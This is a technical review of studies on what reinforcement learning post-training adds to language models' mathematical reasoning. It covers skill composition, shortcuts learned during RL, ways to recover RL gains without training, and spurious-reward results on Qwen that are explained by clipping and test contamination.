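The models with one strategy plateaued at about 60% and 50%. After RL on the longer problems, the backward-only model solved 96% of inversion problems but only 12% of evaluation problems, no more than before RL. It never learned to carry out the steps in order. After SFT, the model with both strategies chose between them at random, but within about 40 RL training steps it had learned which one suited which problem.

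Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. They distinguish it from strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at carrying out a strategy it already uses. Strategy improvement was slower and required problems longer than those in the SFT data. RL on short problems helped only the model that had two strategies to choose from.

Selection can also make a habit more common during RL. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. The model was matching its strategy to the type of problem, and most of the problems were of one type. It had not become better at forward reasoning or come to favour it in general. Something similar could explain why self-checking becomes more common when developers train reasoning models on hard mathematics.

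No new strategy appeared in these runs, but they were short (at most 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems), and the KL penalty kept the models close to their starting point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that others have reported new abilities after much longer RL on difficult problems.

### Can RL teach a model to combine skills?

Many hard problems require combining familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, so several groups have tested whether RL can teach a model to do this. Results on *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, were mostly negative. After RL on two separate skills, a model often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases it still failed when a problem required both.

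Yuan and colleagues suspected that such training gave the model no reason to combine anything. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 25 operations on strings of letters under meaningless names like func_16. One operation removes repeated letters, and another reverses the string. The model learned each operation on its own, from worked examples with the definition removed. They then ran RL on problems that used either one operation or two nested operations, and tested the model on operations it had not practised during RL.

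RL on single operations raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on three nested operations stayed near zero. RL that included pairs of operations raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three nested operations and from 1% to 15% on four. On problems with five operations, the RL-trained model's lead over the model before RL grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the lead shrinking as attempts increased.

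Training by imitation on the same problems worked much less well than RL. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled solutions to the two-operation problems, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. The resulting model solved 15% of problems with new pairs of operations and at most 2.6% of those with three operations, compared with 64% and 27% for the model trained with RL.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on nested string operations, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model that had not learned the basics did not improve at Countdown after the same RL.

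It's less clear that the model had never been able to combine operations. Llama must have seen a lot of code with nested functions during pretraining. Before RL, more than half of its failures on three-operation problems came from ignoring the nesting, for example by working out only one function. It had just been fine-tuned on about 116,000 solutions to problems with a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL might then have restored an old ability and let the model use it on the new operations. Testing this would require a model whose pretraining data contained no nested functions.

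Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with clock arithmetic, using small problems chained together so that the answer to one became part of the next. If the SFT data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. If the data contained only separate problems, RL on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem on its own.

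The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to one cause. Yuan and colleagues used a model five times as large, about fifty times as many RL problems, twice as many attempts per problem and no KL penalty. Perhaps the most important difference is the number of parts in the easiest combined problems in the RL data. Yuan's had two parts, and the starting model could often solve them given enough attempts, while Krishnamurthy's had at least three. If Krishnamurthy's model almost never completed a three-part chain, GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce. A simple way to check would be to add two-part chains to the RL data but not to the SFT data.

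Later work mostly agrees that for RL to teach a model to combine skills, the training problems have to require combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but RL on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a formal model of the same idea, in which RL helps with unfamiliar tasks by recombining familiar steps.

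The form of the combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and their solutions included tree shapes that were new to them. They learned balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeper, lopsided ones. Forms nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), remained fragile even compared with other trees of the same depth. The effect of shape suggests that RL does more than teach models to write longer solutions.

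### Shortcuts that appear during RL

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that RL can create new abilities. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters, whose rules let certain strings shrink to one letter. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". In pretraining, the model saw long chains of single steps that either shrank or expanded strings. In RL, it had to shrink a long word to a target letter, and the reward depended only on the form of the output and the final letter.

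The model could output at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had started to take shortcuts. For example, it turned "bae" straight into "a", merging two legal steps that pretraining had always shown separately. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check that such shortcuts were valid. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

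Fine-tuning the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to failed attempts, which GRPO uses and imitation discards. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, the advantage was +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Suppose an invalid shortcut occurs in one success and five failures. Its total weight is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so GRPO makes it less likely. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the whole successful attempt, including the invalid shortcut.

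The pretraining data still affected how many shortcuts RL produced. When shrinking steps seldom followed one another in that data, RL produced few shortcuts, even if the total number of shrinking steps was the same as in a run that produced many shortcuts. The model apparently needed practice at carrying out several steps in a row before RL could compress them.

These results depend on the length limit. The pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems by single steps if it had been allowed to write more, so RL taught it a shorter way to do something that may have been within its reach. But the shortcuts were new, so RL did more than select among complete solutions that the model already produced.

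Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within a similar limit. The model first learned through SFT what made-up symbols meant and how to remove one part of a circuit at a time. Four levels, with 40 problems each, were too long for that method. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the problems at these levels within 16 attempts, whereas before RL it rarely solved any within 1,024.

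The two shortcuts required in the RL problems worked on all 42 test circuits that needed them, even with new variable names. Another shortcut, which neither the SFT examples nor the RL problems had required, worked on 7 of 9. This is good evidence that the model learned operations rather than fixed strings. It is weaker evidence that the model first learned them through RL, because Qwen has certainly read about Boolean logic, and made-up symbols hide that knowledge but don't remove it.

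### Raising the difficulty in stages

If a model learns most from problems it can only just solve, a developer could keep making the training problems harder as the model improves. Cai and colleagues tried this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Before each of three training rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to get a correct answer. They then chose problems for GRPO that were hard but that the model still sometimes solved.

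Averaged over two years of AIME problems and MATH500, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RL ranged from a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B to a loss of 15 for Llama, so its results can support either side of the dispute, depending on the model.

The curriculum's gain may not be due to RL. Before each round of RL, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions, written by a stronger teacher model, to problems at or just beyond the limit of what the student could solve. Even so few solutions could have supplied the missing ideas, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's solutions alone and none with the curriculum alone, so their results show only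 the combined effect.

Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15% of MATH500 at the first attempt, against 50% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A length limit or a strict answer format may have hidden much of its ability. If so, part of the measured gain could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

### From small models to frontier mathematics

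The controlled experiments show that RL can give a model abilities it did not have before, at least in the models and tasks tested. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. The artificial tasks have a few clean rules and a perfect checker, and the skills a model needs are known in advance. A frontier model has been trained on so much text that few tasks are wholly new to it, which gives RL more skills to combine but makes it harder to prove that a combination is new. Developers also run RL for longer and on more varied problems, so failures in short runs on small models don't show what commercial training can achieve.

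On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before.

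After this, it would be hard to argue that language models only repeat solutions from their training data. But Yue and colleagues made a different claim, that RL finds nothing the base model couldn't have sampled. For a long proof, this claim loses most of its practical meaning. If a base model gave every token of a particular 10,000-token argument a probability of 90%, it could in theory produce the whole text, but only about once in 10⁴⁵⁷ attempts.

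We also can't tell from the proof which stage of training made it possible. Pretraining supplied the mathematical literature, and mid-training or SFT may have supplied examples of long proofs. RL may have taught Claude to combine known methods, to notice its own mistakes or just to keep going. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. If Claude could also test its steps in Lean as it worked, that would have helped at runtime too. To isolate the effect of RL, Anthropic would have to give the same guidance, tools and computing time to a version of the model trained without RL.

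## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning can be had without training?

If a base model can match the score of its RL-trained version after a change to its prompt, its sampling rule or the first words of its answer, then the ability to reach that score was already in its parameters, and RL mainly got the model to use it by default. This only follows if the change doesn't supply the missing knowledge, as giving the model the answers would.

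Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compare several such changes by their recovery rate:

R = (score with the change − base score) / (RL score − base score)

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without any SFT first, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. RL raised the share of correct attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%. These are the results of three changes to how the base model runs:

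| | Score (%) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 0% |
| First word fixed as "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.74 | 51% |
| The RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32 | 100% |

The base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

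### Sampling more probable answers

The first change Zhang and colleagues tried was power sampling, from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and samples answers in proportion to the result. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the two methods can favour different answers. Suppose one answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, the squares are 0.16 for the first answer and 0.04 for each of the others, so power sampling begins with A 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, so it begins with A 31% of the time.

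Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sampler has to approximate. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in everything written so far, rewrites the text from there and usually keeps whichever version is more probable under the base model. In Karan and Du's tests it did this ten times per block and used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With α = 4, they got these scores on MATH500:

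| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from GRPO. But a low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so the recovery rate depends heavily on which sampling rule is used for the base score. For Phi, power sampling's recovery rate was 1,800%, mostly because the RL run was weak and GRPO added only 0.6 points.

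*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) avoids this confusion by making two separate comparisons. It runs the base and RL models under the same sampling rule to measure what RL changed, then checks whether the base model can match the RL model's score under other sampling rules and larger budgets.

Zhang and colleagues measured gains against base models already sampled at a fairly low temperature (0.6). On MATH500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, or 18 to 27% of the gain from RL. It brought no consistent benefit on AIME, where it averaged 10.9% across the 120 problems, compared with 11.7% for always picking the most probable token. The share of answers that ended in repetition doubled to 13%, perhaps because repetitive text is often highly probable under a language model.

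Answer length may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Karan and Du's answers averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, while answers to AIME problems run to thousands, and the sampler had the same number of rewrites to improve them. A better sampler might do more. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), reports better results from cutting the text where the model is uncertain instead of at random. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar restriction on AIME and got 9.8%.

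### Fixing the opening of the answer

The RL model in Zhang and colleagues' study consistently opens its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from RL, though forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17%. Some of the benefit may come from getting the model to start answering at all. In 43% of cases, the base model's most probable first token was "Assistant", which continues the chat format instead of starting a solution.

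Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found openings with much larger effects. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that a base model was most likely to write, sampled answers to 30 training problems after each one, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. For Olmo-3-7B, this gave a full stop and blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B it gave "Alright" and a comma. They then used the same opening for every test problem:

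| | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

This is strong evidence that the base models already had the ability. The search used neither correct answers nor the RL model, and choosing one of 20 openings adds less than 5 bits of information. The mathematics in the rest of the answer therefore had to come from the base model's parameters.

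Olmo scored 27 to 42% on MATH500 when its answers began with one of five random pairs of tokens, so not just any disruption helps. Some openings made the answers about twice as long as "Okay" did, but the model scored lower with them than with no fixed opening, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

RL made the effective openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own GRPO runs, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen. Olmo scores 78% after this opening and 42% on average, which implies about 36% after other openings. Using the opening 65% of the time would therefore raise its average to about 63%, even if RL changed nothing else. When the base model continued openings written by the RL model, it reached the RL model's accuracy.

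The effect of fixing the opening depends on the prompt and the model. An RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH500 with its training prompt, and fixing the opening made no difference. With another prompt it scored 54%, and the fixed opening raised this to 92%. RL had apparently taught the model to start its answers well with the training prompt but not with the other one. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 2 to 3 points, as it already writes full solutions without a fixed opening.

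It isn't clear why the opening "Alright" recovered the whole gain on AIME for Qwen3-14B but only about a third for Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen. The prompts, token limits and RL training data also differed. A weaker RL run produces a smaller gain, so the same opening can recover a larger share of it.

### Where the openings get their effect

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this association with reasoning gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of mid-training from an earlier version of the model, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout. When forced to open with "Chicken", a model trained on the ordinary data scored 2.4% on MATH500 and on one problem invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% with the same opening, and it still used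 "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in other contexts.

After the researchers removed "okay" from this data, the model still scored 38.3% when they supplied the word, probably because "okay" was already an effective opening before mid-training. But the model almost never produced the word on its own, as its probability after the prompt and blank line fell from 15% to about 1 in 2 million. To remove the word's effect, the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After that, a model forced to open with "Okay" wrote a new question instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

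Prompt instructions can work in the same way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy, compared with 6% with the original data. "Think step by step" gave 15% with the edited data.

Here too, part of the gain from RL depends on mid-training. During mid-training, the model learns to associate a word with careful reasoning, and RL then makes it produce that word more often. The association may be unusually strong in Olmo and in SmolLM3, the other model that Wang and colleagues retrained, because both were trained on many synthetic reasoning examples with similar openings.

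### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

The 90.5% recovery (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%) in Zhang and colleagues' study came from running the base and RL models side by side on the same text. The software used the RL model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. About 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, came from the RL model. *Sparse but Critical* had earlier swapped tokens wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount, with similar results, according to Zhang and colleagues.

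The 4% figure makes the RL model's contribution look smaller than it was. The RL model read the whole text at every step, and its top token was always the combined system's most probable choice. Where the two models agreed, sampling from the base model usually gave that token. So the test traces the gain to a small share of the choices, but it doesn't show that the base model could have made those choices alone. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it. The combined system's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

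Zhang and colleagues then tested whether something simpler could replace the RL model. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so they forced the base model to write "Wait" at points where the two models often differed. The base model's score fell to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. In a sample of successful answers, about 75% were changes of wording and the like, and fewer than 3% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

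The base model's uncertainty was much better for predicting where the RL model would differ than for choosing the right token there. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities could distinguish positions where RL had changed the probabilities a lot from other positions about 97% of the time. But where the two models disagreed, using the base model's top token added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", while using the RL model's tokens added 5.2.

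Some evidence suggests that base models can at least write the steps that RL models use. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares an RL model's correct solutions with its base model's failed attempts at the same problems, looking for steps that the failed attempts lack. In 50 randomly chosen pairs, a human checker confirmed ten such steps, nine of which appeared elsewhere in the base model's samples. The sample is tiny, and writing a step in one attempt is easier than choosing it when a solution needs it.

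The recovery rates in the table at the start of this section can't be added together, because the changes overlap. Every answer with borrowed tokens also began with "Alright", so the 90.5% already includes whatever that word contributed. The later tokens added another 56% of the gain after that opening, but they might have helped more or less after a different one. Testing this would require borrowing the later tokens while keeping the base model's own opening, and Zhang and colleagues did not report such a run.

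Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of problems and the RL model 61.4%. A system that picked one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same accuracy on a single attempt, solved 61.5%. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't require all the narrowing that RL caused, although running both models at every step takes more computation per attempt.

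### Steering the base model's reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, also consulted a trained model throughout, but took much less information from it. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal activations. During a test, the base model wrote the text. Where its next token differed from the trained model's, the software used the trained model's activations to pick a category and added the matching vector.

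In four pairs where the trained model had learned by RL alone, these hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain on average, with the software steering only 5 to 12% of the tokens. Picking the category at random cut recovery to between 20 and 28% in the two pairs tested, and using random vectors made the model worse than the base. In four pairs where the trained model had learned by SFT on another model's reasoning, the hybrids recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas SFT on another model's reasoning adds new kinds.

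The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. A hybrid can succeed only if the base model responds usefully to a few broad categories. If the hybrid fails, the base model may lack the skill, or the vectors may bring it out poorly, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

The 76% average also combines some very different results. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the hybrid recovered 94% of the gain on GSM8K but 60% on MATH500, where it scored 81.8% and the RL model scored 95.8%. The 32-billion-parameter base model also did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on both tests, although larger models are usually better at mathematics. The larger model may have handled the prompt or the 2,048-token limit badly. If so, some of the recovered gain came from removing that handicap.

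### Learning to present the answer

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from answer formatting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, rewarding only correct answers in a prescribed wrapper. They measured both strict accuracy, which required the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which did not.

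| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with the wrapper. If RL had only taught the model to use the wrapper more often, strict accuracy would have risen to about 14.7%, so most of the measured gain came from formatting.

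The steered model in the last row had no RL training. Du and colleagues used one sparse autoencoder for the starting model and all the saved versions from the RL run, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that RL strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding these features to the starting model's activations reproduced the effect of RL on all three measures, within the margin of error. Finding the features required RL training, because they came from a comparison with the RL model, but the steered model generated its answers without using the RL model.

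Worked examples in the prompt can also produce much of the gain from reinforcement learning (RL). In another comparison, they raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the RL model scored 76.0%. On MATH500, a harder test, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model scored 61.4%. The examples therefore recovered 97% of the RL gain on GSM8K and 36% on MATH500.

Missing answers matter in other RL runs too. During Zhang and colleagues' training, the share of attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. But this explains little of their gain on AIME, where only 12% of the base model's attempts lacked a valid answer. If it had finished those attempts and got them right as often as the rest, its score would have risen from 10% to about 11.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that problems with more missing answers before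 RL tended to gain more from it, but the correlation is weak (0.26).

Longer training improved the accuracy of the answers as well as their format. Du and colleagues found that progress had stalled in the short run because the learning rate was scheduled to shrink. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. The share of answers with the wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3%.

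The RL model also needed certain features for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the base model added only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active as the RL model wrote its answer but faded in the base model, and strengthening them by a constant amount evidently couldn't make up for that.

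A base model can sometimes solve problems that it appears able to solve only after RL. Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and that the RL model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

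## Why did random rewards improve some models?

If a base model already has much of the ability that RL brings out, even a bad reward might be enough to bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, drawing on the same collection of problems, and changed the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 instead of 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are its gains after 300 steps:

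| An answer gets 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer rule, the researchers kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

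Rewarding correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points, but random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain. Anyone who had tested only the correct-answer reward would have wrongly credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers. Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that RL works without a meaningful reward.

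### How a coin toss can favour old habits

GRPO makes rewarded answers more likely and answers that get 0 less likely. If 12 of Qwen's 16 answers use a good method, the coin toss will reward about 6 of them and penalise about 6, and these effects cancel out on average. So random rewards don't help simply because most of Qwen's answers are good.

Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% within a batch, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. The reverse applies once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. If the pushes are random, clipping therefore tends to pull the probability back towards its starting value.

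*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out what this means for tokens the model is likely to write. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either one, so the upward and downward effects of clipping roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the token can cross only the lower limit, and clipping can only raise its probability. The same is true of any token above about 0.83, so text that the model was already very likely to write becomes even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

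Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and makes up the output, since it can't run the code. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

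After 150 steps with random rewards, the model scored 65.0%, a net gain of 78 correct answers. Most of that gain came from problems where the model switched to using code. It had originally answered 175 problems without code, and it now used code for 142 of them. Its correct answers on those 142 rose from 34 to 98, a gain of 64.

Shao and colleagues also changed the models' use of Python directly. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, while the same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen, as expected, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. More frequent use of code therefore can't fully explain the gains. The researchers suggest that RL may also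 have reduced repetition.

Correct rewards also raised the share of answers with code at first, but the share fell again as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it didn't learn from random ones.

### Is clipping really the cause?

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain from random rewards, although performance in some runs rose or fell sharply by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but by February 2026 their abstract presented clipping as the explanation.

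Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Qwen's performance stayed flat when they trained it on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the average reward more faithfully. They also tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good choices, and it came to favour whichever choice had been more likely at the start. But when they trained Qwen using GRPO with random rewards, performance improved with one random seed and got worse with another. If GRPO were steadily pushing Qwen towards a good habit, the results should have been more consistent.

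In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result to Shao and colleagues. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, it often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

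That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because random pushes partly cancel over time while a consistent bias adds up. Over 300 steps, random pushes of size 17 would typically move a model about 17 × √300, or 294 units, which is close to the 300 units that steady pushes of size 1 would move it. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

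Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G answers are correct, they put the expected damage at

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, but also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. In each case it equals the signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average no useful signal is left. The formula may help explain why strong models are harder to harm, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

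### Had Qwen seen the test?

A simpler explanation for Qwen's gains, proposed by Wu and colleagues, is that its pretraining data included the test problems. That data isn't public, so they looked for signs of the problems in the model's output. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue with the most probable token at each step.

The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the opening words of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B added the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and reached the correct answer, 7.

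Llama's results suggest that few of the matches came from endings that are easy to guess. Qwen also did far worse on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed none of them and answered 2% correctly. These results are strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the training data.

Contamination and clipping can work together. Wu and colleagues think clipping strengthened memorised answers, which already had high probabilities, while Shao and colleagues think it strengthened a useful method. These two explanations are hard to separate because some of Qwen's solutions to incomplete problems contained Python code, which Qwen may have memorised along with the problems.

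Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen had trained on problems with the same wording as the test but different numbers. Shao and colleagues had found that the model still solved familiar problems when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. Near-copies in the training data would explain both findings well, but not how Qwen could complete so many of the original problems exactly.

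A large part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards may also have come from making up for a bad prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could reach without that format. According to the slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

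### Random rewards on new problems

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 steps and, separately, on 700 with 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others of each length. The answers often had many decimals, so an exact match was rare. The "correct" reward therefore gave partial credit for close answers:

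r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right answer. The full formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the right answer is 50 and the model answers 50.2, the reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.002, or 0.898.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The small improvements on 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format, faded on 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when they reversed the reward.

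Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500. But this experiment also changed the task from competition mathematics to long decimal arithmetic, and it used different training problems and a different correct reward. Perhaps Qwen had no habit that helped with this kind of calculation.

AIME offers a closer comparison, because its format stays the same from year to year. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two years' problems, and Wu and colleagues ran their completion test on both:

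| | Endings reproduced from the first 60% | Gain from RL without correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 10.2 points with random rewards |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | −0.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the reward |

Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on the 2025 problems, which were too new to be in Qwen's training data. Each year has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is consistent with contamination.

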